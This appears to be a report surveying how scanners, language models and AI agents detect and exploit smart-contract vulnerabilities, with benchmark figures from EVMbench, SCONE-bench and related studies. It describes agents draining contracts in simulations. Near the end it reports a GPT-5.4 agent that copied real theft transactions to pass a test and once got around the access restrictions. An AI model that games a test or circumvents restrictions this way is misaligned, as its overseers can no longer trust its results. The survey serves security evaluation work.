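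Xue et al. (2020) saw this problem on a larger scale when they ran Slither and two other tools on 11,714 contracts. The tools raised many false alarms because they did not recognise many of the ways programmers had found to prevent reentrancy. But a tool that ignored every function with a lock would miss real vulnerabilities, as it would have at GMX. Ressi and colleagues tested contracts that lock the withdrawal function but leave a transfer function open, and Mythril was among the tools that misjudged some of them.

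Slither also raised a false alarm in OpenZeppelin's widely used library of contract code. After Slither's developers corrected how it handled loops, it flagged a library function that already had a guard. A contributor, 0xalpharush, turned the warning off by adding a comment to the code. An agent should remove such comments before it scans a stranger's contract, because a malicious author could use them to hide warnings.

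### Three generations of tests

Durieux and colleagues ran the largest early evaluation, now mostly of historical interest. They tested nine tools on 69 contracts with 115 labelled faults, then on 47,518 distinct contracts from Ethereum, using 564 days of computing time. On the labelled contracts, Mythril found 31 faults, Slither found 20, and all nine tools together found 48 (42%). The combined tools found 7 of 8 reentrancy faults and 19 of 22 arithmetic faults, but only 5 of 19 access-control faults and none of the 31 cases of predictable randomness.

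At least one tool reported a fault in 44,589 of the Ethereum contracts, or 94%, so an agent that refused to call any contract with a warning could have called only about 6% of them. It could instead have refused only those contracts where several tools reported the same fault. Four or more tools reported reentrancy, for example, in only 133 contracts. But agreement between scanners can be misleading when the contract is a trap. HoneyBadger, the trap finder that Ferreira Torres and colleagues built, was one of the nine tools. It identified 15 contracts as traps imitating reentrancy, and three other tools reported the flaw in those contracts as real.

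In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) ran five tools on the contracts involved in 127 real attacks to see which ones the tools could have prevented. The attacks caused $2.3 billion in losses. The tools had rules for the causes of only 32 attacks and detected 11 of those, which accounted for $149.8 million of the losses. All 11 involved reentrancy. Slither detected all of them, Mythril detected one, and the other three tools detected none. None of the tools had rules for the two most common causes, which were missing logic or checks (42 attacks) and manipulated prices (29 attacks).

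Scanners probably prevent more thefts than this suggests, because developers who run one before release can fix the faults it finds, leaving thieves with the ones it misses. But an agent calls contracts after they are released, so the lower figure is closer to what it should expect.

Abdelaziz and colleagues made the most recent broad comparison. They ran six tools on 378 vulnerable and 275 safe contracts, covering reentrancy, integer overflow and functions that let anyone destroy the contract, the type of fault that froze the Parity wallets. Here are their results for reentrancy and destruction for three of the tools:

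| Tool | Reentrancy missed | Reentrancy false alarms | Destruction missed | Destruction false alarms | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slither | 1.1% | 17.8% | 49.1% | 25.8% | Under 2 seconds |
| ConFuzzius | 2.1% | 8.9% | 66.8% | 4.5% | 8–9 minutes |
| Mythril | 80.0% | 6.7% | 69.5% | 4.5% | 8–12 minutes |

Suppose an agent runs Slither's reentrancy check on the 1,000 contracts from the earlier example, and all 50 unsafe ones have a reentrancy flaw. At these rates, it would get about 49 correct warnings and 169 false ones, so fewer than one warning in four would be correct. It would miss at most one unsafe contract.

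That near-perfect recall is partly due to how the researchers labelled the contracts. To confirm a reentrancy flaw, they checked whether a function paid out before it updated its stored variables, a test close to Slither's own rule. They also left out price manipulation and flash loans because they expected detection rates near zero.

Ressi and colleagues ran harder tests. Slither found 95% of the reentrancy flaws in their 432 collected contracts, with 88% precision. They then wrote 143 short contracts that use newer features of Solidity and include deliberately awkward cases. On these, Slither found 82% of the flaws with 71% precision, still the best overall score of the conventional analysers. Four tools that had handled at least some of the older contracts could not process any of the new ones. The researchers also relabelled 28 of the 145 contracts that earlier datasets listed as having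 reentrancy flaws, judging them safe.

Mythril's scores depend heavily on the test. Its recall for reentrancy was 20% in Abdelaziz and colleagues' test and 48% on Ressi and colleagues' collected contracts. *Decoupling Reentrancy Protection from Smart Contract Implementation Logic* (2026) reports 64% on 70 vulnerable contracts, compared with 71% for Slither. In *Open-World Assertion Checking for Smart Contracts via Game Semantics* (2025), Mythril flagged 21 of 23 vulnerable contracts but also 21 of 23 safe ones, so its warnings didn't help tell them apart. Slither flagged all 23 vulnerable contracts and only two safe ones. Differences in versions, settings and time limits may explain part of the variation, but an agent's designer can't expect the recall from any one of these tests to hold in use.

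These tools' warnings are often wrong. In *V2E* (2026), two experts checked the warnings from Slither, Mythril and ConFuzzius and judged most of them false.

### Faults that fit no pattern

A scanner may have a rule for a fault and still miss most examples of it. *A Risk-Stratified Benchmark Dataset for Bad Randomness (SWC-120) Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts weak randomness into nine groups of patterns. Slither's rule partly covers one group, and Mythril's is similarly narrow. Neither tool detected any of the vulnerable contracts in the dataset. *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models* (2026) planted 25 types of fault and tested Slither and two other tools on them. Together, the tools detected 9 of the types, and most of the correct warnings concerned a few types that are easy to recognise from how the code is written.

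Other faults have no characteristic pattern. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) separates generic faults, such as reentrancy, from faults of business logic, which depend on what a contract is for. For example, a lending contract might let people borrow 90% of the value of their collateral. This limit may be reasonable if the collateral is a token pegged to the dollar but reckless if its price can halve overnight, even though the code could be identical in both cases.

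Rule-based tools have similar trouble with code that depends on prices. A line that reads a price from a trading pool looks the same whether the pool holds $100 million or $10,000, but manipulating the price costs much less in the smaller pool. Specialised detectors also miss some attacks. *Price is Only the Symptom* (2026) examines several detectors, including DeFiRanger, which searches transactions for typical flows of money. DeFiRanger missed attacks that exploited a protocol's own share calculations or exchange rates, because these attacks need not produce those flows.

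Tools can find some business logic flaws if they have a model of how the money should move. *DeFiScreener* (2026) reports a test on 11 attacks that exploited such flaws. The fuzzer ItyFuzz identified four, the symbolic testing tool Halmos identified two, and Foray, a tool built for attacks on financial logic, identified nine. Comparing the contracts with past attacks brought the total to 11 for each tool, but that method depends on new attacks resembling old ones.

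Malicious intent is even harder to express as a rule. Suppose the contract with the locked withdrawal function gains another function that lets the owner change anyone's recorded balance. The reentrancy rule would report nothing new, because outsiders still can't exploit reentrancy, and the new function would count as protected because it checks that the caller is the owner. Yet the owner could now take every depositor's money. Nine of the attacks that Chaliasos and colleagues studied involved a contract disguised as a token, and none of their five tools had a rule for that either.

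A clean scan is therefore weak evidence of safety, and sometimes a contract that passes is slightly more likely to be a trap than one that hasn't been scanned. For example, if 50 of 1,000 contracts are traps of a kind the scanner has no rule for, and it wrongly flags 17.8% of the 950 safe ones, it clears all 50 traps and 781 safe contracts. Traps then make up 6% of the cleared contracts, up from 5% before the scan.

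### What the toolmakers promise

Trail of Bits' *Slither* (2018) advertises that the tool finds real vulnerabilities in a few seconds with little or no help from the user. The company's current catalogue entry, also titled *Slither*, recommends it for quick triage before an audit and for continuous scanning. Neither promises a verdict that code is safe. Feist and colleagues, who developed Slither, tested it on 1,000 heavily used contracts. It took an average of 0.79 seconds per contract and failed to analyse 0.1% of them. They reviewed a sample of its reentrancy warnings and judged 10.9% false, compared with 25% to 91.3% for three competitors.

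At that speed, an agent can scan the exchange, the contracts it calls and every later version of each. The same version of Slither with the same settings also gives the same warnings for the same code, so the agent's owner can check afterwards which warnings the agent had when it made the call. But this repeatability helps dishonest authors too, because they can test a trap against Slither before publishing it.

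Persuasive text has little effect on a scanner. Slither's reentrancy rule tracks reads and writes, so a reassuring function name doesn't change the result, and the only comments that do are those that turn warnings off. Persuasive text affects language models more. Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, found that these models rely partly on the names in the code, which leads to many false alarms.

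False alarms are also less of a problem for an agent than for a person. A third of the practitioners in Abdelaziz and colleagues' survey said too many false positives led them to ignore warnings. An agent can go through hundreds of warnings without getting bored, or have a language model sort them.

The agent may learn more from Slither's summaries than from its warnings. Slither can list which functions check the caller's identity, which variables the owner can change, and which functions call which others. In the running example, the agent could find out within seconds that the exchange's owner can change the fee or redirect payments, even if the scan produced no warnings. The agent still has to understand what the exchange is for to judge whether an honest exchange would need those powers.

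## How accurately language models classify contract code

A language model may be able to judge whether an honest exchange would need the powers that Slither lists, because it was trained on a lot of writing about exchanges as well as a lot of code. The simplest test is to show a model some code and ask whether it is unsafe, without letting it run anything. Agents that explore a whole project and run tests need to be measured separately.

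### The first GPT-4 tests

In *When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 142 contracts from SmartBugs, a public collection with labelled flaws. They removed the comments because these marked where the flaws were. Their prompt named nine types of flaw and asked the model to think step by step and check for each one. They then used a second prompt, in a fresh session, to turn the written answer into a yes or no for each type, because asking for that format at the start made the answers worse.

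GPT-4 found most of the flaws but also reported many that were not on the list. Averaged over the nine types, its recall was 88% and its precision 23%, so about three in four warnings were wrong. Precision was 54% for unchecked calls, where a contract doesn't check whether a call it made failed, but only 7% for denial of service. Two contracts were too long for the model to process.

Every contract in SmartBugs has at least one vulnerability, so a false alarm in this test means that GPT-4 named a flaw that was not in the contract's label. The study therefore cannot measure how often GPT-4 would judge a contract with no vulnerabilities to be safe.

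*Evaluation of ChatGPT's Smart Contract Auditing Capabilities Based on Chain of Thought* (2024) tested GPT-4 on a different collection and seven types of flaw, and reported 96.6% precision but only 37.8% recall. This suggests that GPT-4 misses most flaws, whereas the 2023 study suggested that it warns too often. *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts* (2025) also found that GPT-4o's results on 400 real-world cases were very different from its results on SmartBugs.

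### The same prompt on other models

*When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci, 2026) repeated the 2023 test with the same GPT-4 version, contracts and prompts. Average recall (90%) and precision (24%) hardly changed, but results for individual vulnerability types were less stable. Recall for front-running, in which someone profits by getting a transaction in ahead of another person's, fell from 70% to 50%.

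They then gave the same task to four openly available models of different designs. A dense transformer uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters at a time, and a recurrent model compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory. The last column is recall minus the false-positive rate. A model that flagged contracts at random would score zero, however often it flagged them.

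| Model | Design | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | Dense transformer | 90% | 36% | 54 points |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Mixture of experts | 75% | 33% | 42 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | Dense transformer | 83% | 55% | 28 points |
| RWKV-7 | Recurrent | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Mixture of experts | 29% | 19% | 10 points |

The two mixture-of-experts models behaved quite differently, so a model's design is a poor guide to whether it will warn too much or too little. The models also differ in size and training, and the study could not separate those effects from the effect of design. RWKV-7 did better on reentrancy, where the fault is often inside one function, than on access control. Iuliano and colleagues suggest that its compressed memory loses connections between distant parts of a contract.

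SmartBugs is older than all five models and easy to find online, so the training data for any of them may have included the answers. Removing the comments does not prevent this contamination.

### Safe and unsafe versions of the same contract

A model can score well by recognising the kind of code that tends to be vulnerable. To make that harder, Susan and colleagues tested 15 models on 88 pairs of short contracts covering 49 types of flaw. In each pair, the first contract has a flaw and the second is nearly identical but lacks it. A good detector should report the flaw in the first contract but not in the second.

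The original files often gave the answer away, because the name of the file or function stated the flaw. Susan and colleagues therefore made a second set with neutral names. They also tried a longer prompt, which told the model to work out what must always be true of the contract, search for transactions that would break it, and report only realistic risks. In some runs they added Slither's report. Some models ran both locally and through a provider's service, which made 18 configurations in all. Averaging the published counts over all of them gives these rates:

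| Names | Prompt | Slither's report | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original | Short | No | 52% | 29% |
| Neutral | Short | No | 31% | 23% |
| Neutral | Step by step | No | 23% | 16% |
| Neutral | Short | Yes | 38% | 24% |
| Neutral | Step by step | Yes | 29% | 14% |

Changing the names cut recall from 52% to 31%, although the code still did the same thing. Recall for Grok 4.1 Fast in reasoning mode, one of the two best configurations on the neutral set, fell from 68% to 43%.

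The step-by-step prompt made the models more reluctant to report problems without making them better at telling the two versions apart. Sardenberg, Busson and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Reasoning Approaches for Error Detection in Solidity Smart Contracts*, where asking GPT-4.1 to reason first raised its recall from 90% to 98% and lowered its precision from 70% to 65%. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the difference, since only Susan and colleagues told the models to leave out minor findings. An agent's designer can make a model give more or fewer warnings by changing a sentence in the prompt.

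Giving the models Slither's report helped a little, but they tended to repeat it. The number of warnings that matched Slither's rose by 354% for one Qwen model and by 276% for a DeepSeek model whose prompt told it to try to disprove Slither's findings. When a model has already read a scanner's report, its agreement adds little evidence. An agent would learn more by asking the model without the report and then comparing its answer with the scanner's.

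The scoring also leaves out many warnings, because it counts only the flaw each pair was built around. On the neutral files, Grok 4.1 Fast in reasoning mode produced 822 warnings for 176 short contracts, an average of nearly five each. An agent that refused to call any contract with a warning would probably have refused almost all of them.

### Misleading names

Susan and colleagues removed helpful names but did not add false ones. Studies of other software have tested misleading names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that they led models to confident wrong answers, and that people made similar mistakes. Models trained to reason at length were less affected. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that removing or contradicting names could change a model's conclusions about a program even though its behaviour stayed the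 same.

Models can also give a bad explanation for a correct verdict. *Beyond True or False* (2026) scored the reasoning in models' vulnerability reports using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Edits that left the program's behaviour unchanged reduced this score by 26.7%, or by 14.5% when the prompt included guidance from the Common Weakness Enumeration.

An agent could replace all the names in the code with neutral ones, ask the model again, and see whether the verdict changes. It should keep the original code too, because names help show what the author led callers to expect. A dishonest author can also use things other than names to influence the reviewer.

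### Asking whether a contract is malicious

Most of these tests concern honest mistakes. *ContractLens* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead used 32,141 contracts from Binance Smart Chain, labelled for ten features associated with fraud, such as the power to stop trading or blacklist an address. When simply asked, two small open models did about as well as chance, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B right 50.8% of the time and CodeGemma-7B 46.5%.

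The same models' internal activity contained much more information about the contracts than their answers did. Miao and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity changed when the malicious part of a contract was removed, but stayed steady when only names, comments or formatting changed. They then trained a simple classifier on the activity of those neurons, without changing the models. Its accuracy was 92.4% with Qwen and 90.9% with CodeGemma.

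A contract counted as malicious if it had any one of the ten features, and two thirds of the contracts did. The features include charging a fee and being able to create new tokens, which are also common in honest projects. The classifier may therefore be good at detecting these features without being able to tell whether the owner means to abuse them. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, so an agent that can reach a model only through a provider's service could not use it.

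### Thirteen prompts for thirteen flaws

A model may do better if it looks for one type of flaw at a time. *Tailored Prompts, Targeted Protection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate GPT-4 prompt for each of 13 types. The researchers' software picks out the suspect function, the variables it uses, the other functions it calls and the restrictions on who may call it. The prompt adds rules and examples chosen by experts. The researchers revised the examples when the model misjudged a case, until the results stopped improving.

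The 13 prompts had an average recall of 92%. They correctly cleared 85% of the samples without the flaw according to the abstract, or 87% according to the results table. The general prompt in the 2023 study had almost as high a recall, 88%, but correctly cleared only 66% of the cases without the flaw. However, each of the 13 prompts is a separate detector, so an agent that does not know what is wrong with a contract has to run them all.

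Suppose a contract is safe, each detector clears it 85% of the time, and the detectors err independently. The chance that all 13 clear it is 0.85 multiplied by itself 13 times:

0.85¹³ ≈ 0.12

Only about 12% of safe contracts would pass without a warning.

Using one average for all 13 detectors is a simplification. Their published rates range from 60% for missing events, where a contract fails to log an important change, to 100% for weak randomness. Multiplying the 13 actual rates gives 14%, while using their 87% average for every detector gives 16%, because unequal rates always have a smaller product than equal rates with the same average.

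Whether the detectors make their errors independently matters more. Unusual but harmless code may trigger false alarms from several detectors at once, which concentrates the alarms on fewer contracts and lets more of the others pass. The published rates are consistent with anything from 0% to 60% of safe contracts passing all 13 checks. The share would be 60% if the errors overlapped as much as possible, because the worst detector alone stops the other 40%, and zero if they overlapped as little as possible.

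An agent can improve the odds that safe code passes by dropping checks that are irrelevant to it. Five of the 13 detectors look for problems such as unclear error messages and numbers with too many digits, which are unlikely to cost a caller money. Multiplying the rates for the other eight gives a 35% chance that safe code passes them all. But each detector examines one function at a time, so contracts with more functions need more checks and have more chances of a false alarm. A contract with ten relevant functions would need 130 checks from the full set. If errors were independent, only about one safe contract in 1.5 billion would pass, though that figure is unrealistically low because errors within one contract are surely related.

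The extra warnings also do little to make the cleared group safer. In the earlier example of 1,000 contracts, suppose the 50 unsafe ones have only a reentrancy flaw. If the reentrancy detector matches the average, it misses 8% of them. Each of the other 12 detectors clears them 85% of the time, as it would a safe contract. About 0.6 unsafe and 115 safe contracts pass all 13 detectors, so 0.5% of the cleared group is unsafe. With the reentrancy detector alone, 4 unsafe and about 808 safe contracts would pass, which is also 0.5%. The other 12 detectors only make the group smaller, but the agent still needs them because the next contract may have a different flaw.

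The rates may be too favourable. For rare flaws, some vulnerable test cases also served as examples during prompt design, and the collection contained only 16 cases of weak randomness. The reentrancy prompt includes a rule that a function with a standard reentrancy guard is not vulnerable. This rule removes many false alarms, but a guard did not prevent the theft from GMX.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

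A weak detector can look strong when most of the test samples have flaws. In *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built the GiAnt corpus of 7,711 findings from public audit competitions and tested four models on 386 samples from it. GPT-4o did best, with 92% precision, 87% recall and 81% accuracy. These figures imply that about 90% of the samples had a flaw and that GPT-4o wrongly flagged roughly two thirds of the few safe ones. A program that flagged every sample would have had about 90% accuracy, higher than GPT-4o's.

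*TxBench* (2026) tested four models on transaction records rather than code. Of the 193 transactions, 47% were attacks. The paper also reports a baseline that flags every transaction as an attack, which had an F1 of 0.64, higher than any of the models.

Balanced tests have a different weakness. Half of their contracts are vulnerable, so a model can score 50% without any skill. Boi and Esposito (*Prompt Engineering vs. Fine-Tuning for LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, 2025) tested two small models on invented snippets for Solana and Algorand, two other blockchains. When asked a plain question, Llama 3 8B found none of the Algorand flaws but still scored 50%. Even with better prompts and extra training, neither model averaged more than 65% on either blockchain.

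Sardenberg and colleagues tested the newest OpenAI models in any of these studies, using 200 vulnerable and 200 safe contracts. When asked a direct question, GPT-5.2 had 99% recall and 54% precision, which means it flagged about 166 of the 200 safe contracts as vulnerable. At least 64 of those must have come from Uniswap or OpenZeppelin, since the only other source supplied 102 of the safe contracts. An agent that relied on these answers would refuse to use much of the most heavily reviewed code on Ethereum.

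Some of the other results in that study cannot be right. In one row, the recall and precision given for o4-mini would require it to have flagged 434 contracts, but the study tested only 400. The labels are also a poor match for a caller's needs, because more than a quarter of the labelled weaknesses were code that does nothing, an outdated compiler or a loosely specified compiler version.

Other tests give the model too little code. A GiAnt sample is a fragment of code from an audit, and the tailored prompts had to fit into fewer than 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fragment can look unsafe because it lacks a check that another contract makes, or look harmless because the danger is in other code, as it was in Parity's shared library. A high score on fragments is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge an exchange that depends on half a dozen other contracts.

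Grading written answers adds another source of error. Susan and colleagues used software that compares the meaning of two descriptions, and it matched their manual grading 92% of the time. It was most likely to err by rejecting a correct finding with unusual wording, so true recall may be somewhat higher than reported. Zhang, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o grade explanations from four models, including itself, of what the code does and what could go wrong. On a scale of one to five, it gave its own explanations the highest marks, though even those averaged below three.

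The models in that study were also poor at judging how serious a flaw was. They chose the right severity level less than 38% of the time and often rated minor problems as major. An agent needs to judge severity to decide whether a warning matters for a 100 DAI swap.

Many of the models tested on contract code are old. The more recent ones include GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen 3.5. Susan and colleagues left out Claude Opus 4.5 because of its price, and Iuliano and colleagues excluded reasoning models. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but as agents with tools. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the scores may well understate what the best models can do today. But newer models are not always better at this task. GPT-4.1 had a higher F1 than GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 in Sardenberg and colleagues' test, mainly because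 it flagged fewer safe contracts.

### What a "safe" verdict is worth

How much a model's "safe" verdict should lower an agent's suspicion before it calls a contract depends on the share of unsafe contracts that the model classifies as safe and the share of safe contracts that it correctly classifies as safe.

odds of unsafe after a clean verdict = odds before × (share of unsafe missed ÷ share of safe cleared)

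If the ratio is close to 1, the verdict says almost nothing. Here is what three of the results would mean for 1,000 contracts of which 50 are unsafe, assuming the rates carried over:

| Result | Unsafe missed | Safe cleared | Contracts cleared | Unsafe among cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, direct question | 1% | 17% | 160 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4, 2026 replication | 10% | 64% | 613 | 0.8% |
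| Average of 18 configurations, neutral names | 69% | 77% | 766 | 4.5% |

A clean verdict from GPT-5.2 is the most reassuring, but the model clears so few contracts that an agent could seldom act on one. In the last row, a clean verdict lowers the risk only from 5% to 4.5%. If half of the contracts were unsafe, as may be true of new tokens, 47% of those cleared would still be unsafe. In the last two rows, the model also has to look for only one known type of flaw, which is easier than the agent's task.

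All three rows describe honest mistakes. The small models that Miao and colleagues questioned directly did no better than chance at detecting deliberate fraud, so the ratio is about 1 and a clean verdict is no evidence that the code is safe. TrapHunter did far better on known traps, so language models can clearly outperform a small model asked a plain question.

A verdict that a contract is safe also applies only to the code that the model read. These tests used source code, so they don't measure accuracy on contracts that have only bytecode.

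## What agents find when they can use tools and run tests

Unlike a model that only reads code, an agent can test its answer. It can open every file in a project, follow a call from one contract to the next, look up current balances, and run a test on a private copy of the blockchain. If a function seems to pay out too much, the agent can try to withdraw more than it should and see whether the withdrawal succeeds. The software that gives a model these tools and keeps it working from step to step is called a scaffold, and the same model can do better with one scaffold than with another.

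### EVMbench

In February 2026, OpenAI, the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench, a set of tests based on 40 security audits. Most of the audits were competitions on the site Code4rena, where independent auditors try to find flaws in a project before a deadline. A few tests use code from Tempo, a blockchain built for payments. The agent has no internet access and works in one of three modes.

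In detect mode, the agent reads a project's code and writes an audit report. A language model compares the report with a list of serious flaws that human auditors found, and the score is the share of those flaws the agent reported. In patch mode, the agent edits the code. Its fix counts if the project's own tests still pass and a test that carries out the attack now fails. In exploit mode, the contracts run on a local blockchain and the agent tries to drain their funds. A program then replays the agent's transactions and checks the balances. TechInformed notes that patch and exploit modes use fewer flaws than detect mode.

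According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score in the first EVMbench results, 45.6%. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited about 72% of the flaws it was tested on and fixed 41.5%. The first version of the benchmark had 120 flaws and a best exploit score of 72.2%. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now lists 117 flaws and a best exploit score of 71.0%, but the later studies that reused the benchmark for detection used 120 flaws.

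Agents were better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. OpenAI suggests that this is because exploit mode has an explicit goal, to keep trying until the money is gone, whereas in detect mode agents sometimes stopped after finding one problem. EVMbench also tested agents with hints. GPT-5.2's exploit score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% with hints about how the flaw worked, and to 95.8% with more detailed hints. The paper concludes that the main difficulty was discovering the flaw.

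### Errors in the answer key

OpenZeppelin (2026), the company behind the widely used contract library, published two objections less than two weeks after the release. The first was contamination, meaning the models may have seen the audit reports in training. Most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025 and their reports are public, while the training data runs to May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and to August 2025 for GPT-5.2. Cutting off internet access doesn't solve this problem.

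The second objection was that some of the listed flaws are not real. OpenZeppelin's researchers examined audits from after August 2025, which the models were least likely to have memorised, and judged at least four "high severity" findings invalid because the described attack doesn't work. One was a supposed reentrancy flaw in a function that subtracts each withdrawal from the caller's balance. As in the earlier example, this leaves a thief nothing to gain by calling back, so an agent that correctly judged the function harmless would have lost marks.

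Removing the four disputed flaws from the benchmark's 120 wouldn't change a score much. In a later rerun, Claude Opus 4.6 found 57 of the 120, or 47.5%. Its score would become 45.7% to 49.1%, depending on how many of the disputed four it had reported. But OpenZeppelin reviewed only a small part of the benchmark, since roughly 36 of the 40 projects are older than August 2025. The rest may contain more errors, though perhaps not at the same rate, because all four disputed flaws are in Tempo's code and most of the benchmark comes from competitions.

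### Thefts too recent to remember

The rerun was part of BlockSec's *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, which tested 26 combinations of model, scaffold and effort setting, up from 14 in the original. The best detection score hardly changed, but many other rankings did. In five of six comparisons, a model found more flaws with OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, than with its developer's own scaffold, by up to 5 percentage points. Higher effort settings did not always help. GPT-5.3-Codex found 27.5% of the flaws on low and 22.5% on high. Most combinations ran only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

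A detection score can understate how useful an agent would be to a cautious caller, who needs only one good reason to refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than half of the listed flaws but found at least one in 30 of the 40 projects. In one of the other projects, all 26 combinations missed both listed flaws, which involved how the contracts check linked signatures. Claude Opus 4.6 had reviewed that part of the code and reported it as secure.

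To separate skill from memory, the researchers also collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, by which time all the tested models had been released. Each theft exploited a single serious flaw in a contract already in use. Claude Opus 4.6 again did best, finding the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade (65%).

This is higher than its score on EVMbench, but memory may still have helped it there, because the two tasks differ. The agent had to find one flaw per theft, while EVMbench projects often have several, including some that perhaps nobody has exploited. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison using 541 thefts from the DeFiHackLabs collection. An agent had to name both the type of flaw and the function containing it. Claude Opus 4.7 got both right in 36.3% of the thefts from before 2025 but only 20.9% of those from 2025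 onwards.

Memory probably explains part of the drop in detection, since remembering an article about a theft helps more with naming the flaw than with writing a working exploit. Newer thefts may also be harder, but if that were the whole explanation, scores for writing exploits should have fallen about as much, and they fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. The true effect of memory may be even larger, because Huang and colleagues treat everything from 2025 onwards as new to the models. By OpenZeppelin's dates, at least one model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, had training data from that year.

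The BlockSec study then tested whether five agents could carry out the 22 thefts themselves. Each agent received a copy of the blockchain from one block before the real attack, had up to six hours, and got no hints. None of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain. Some gave up after repeated failed transactions, while others could not combine the necessary steps. The study concluded that finding vulnerabilities is not the main difficulty after all, at least for contracts in real use.

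### SCONE-bench

Agents had already done much better in other tests. In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues released SCONE-bench, a set of the 405 exploited contracts mentioned earlier. An agent had eight 60-minute tries at each contract and succeeded if it ended with at least 0.1 ether more than it started with, or 0.1 BNB on Binance Smart Chain. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts that were robbed after its training data ended.

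In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran an updated version in May 2026 on 12 thefts reported after January 1. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, succeeded on all 12 within eight tries and took $35 million in simulated money. The next-best model took about $20 million. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit Truebit, whose source code was unpublished.

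The dollar totals depend heavily on a few contracts. In the first version of SCONE-bench, two thefts accounted for 92% of the money available from the recent contracts that agents exploited. The number of contracts an agent can break is more informative for a caller than the amount it steals.

### Why the results differ so much

Agents succeeded on all 12 thefts in one test and failed in all 110 attempts in another, but the tests differed in almost every way. Mythos Preview is stronger than any of the models in the BlockSec study. It also had eight tries at each contract instead of one, and the two sets of thefts were different. In the first version of SCONE-bench, agents started with a million ether or BNB to fund their attacks, while the BlockSec agents had to work out how to get the tokens they needed.

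Comparing one model across several tests shows how much the setup matters. Here are three exploit results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Test | What the agent had to work with | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| EVMbench, in the BlockSec rerun | Contracts newly set up on an empty local blockchain | 58.3% of available points |
| CyberChainBench | A copy of the real blockchain, the type and location of the flaw, and 30 minutes with feedback on each attempt | 37.4% of the original thief's profit, on average |
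| BlockSec's recent thefts | A copy of the real blockchain and six hours, but no hints | 0 of 22 thefts |

The three scores are in different units and come from different contracts, so they don't measure exactly how much each kind of help improves performance. But the first and last results, each seen alone, would give very different impressions of the model.

The number of tries matters too. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of exploiting a contract on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is:

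1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

If this held for every contract, the agent would have about an even chance of succeeding on all 12. Mythos Preview may do much better than 30% on a single try, but the result doesn't prove that. A designer who plans to have an agent run one search before each call should therefore look for single-try results, or have it run several searches.

Both samples are also small. An agent that can exploit 13% of such contracts would still fail on all 22 about one time in 20, so the BlockSec result is compatible with some ability. An agent that can exploit 78% of them would succeed on all 12 about as often, so a perfect score on 12 thefts does not rule out missing one flaw in five.

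### When the answers are within reach

Some high scores come from faults in the test. Park and Gleason describe an experiment at a16z crypto, another investment firm, in *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* They chose 20 thefts on Ethereum that involved price manipulation and asked an agent running GPT-5.4 to write a working exploit for each. An exploit counted only if it made more than $100.

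The agent succeeded on 10 of the 20. But Park and Gleason found that the service supplying the source code also gave access to later transactions, including the real thefts. The agent had used these transactions as a guide. With that access blocked, it succeeded on only 2 of the 20. In one case it got around the restrictions, and Park and Gleason had to tighten them.

The agent then received written guidance based on the same 20 thefts and succeeded on 14 of them. Because the guidance covered every type of weakness in the test, this result is closer to an upper limit for that agent than to a forecast of how it would perform on unfamiliar contracts.

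The agent identified the right weakness even in the cases where it could not exploit it. This is less impressive because its instructions told it to look for price manipulation. Its later mistakes are more relevant to a caller. In one case, it found the right strategy but underestimated the profit and gave up. In another, it tried one way to move a price, saw that the price barely changed, and in some runs wrongly concluded that the price source was safe. It also gave up too early when success required a profit of $10,000, even though some of the original thefts had taken more than $1 million. Lowering the requirement to $100 made it more persistent and more successful.

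In real use, an agent should check a contract's past transactions, since they may show that someone has already robbed it. A contract that hasn't been robbed yet has no theft in its history to find, so for a new contract, 2 of 20 is a better guide to what that agent could do than 10 of 20.

### Newer models

Detection scores have risen quickly. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran EVMbench's detect mode with models available in late May 2026. GPT-5.5 found 65.8% of the 120 flaws. They also gave the agents access to 83 "skills", which are folders of instructions and reference material that an agent can open as needed. GPT-5.5 found 80.8% of the flaws with these skills.

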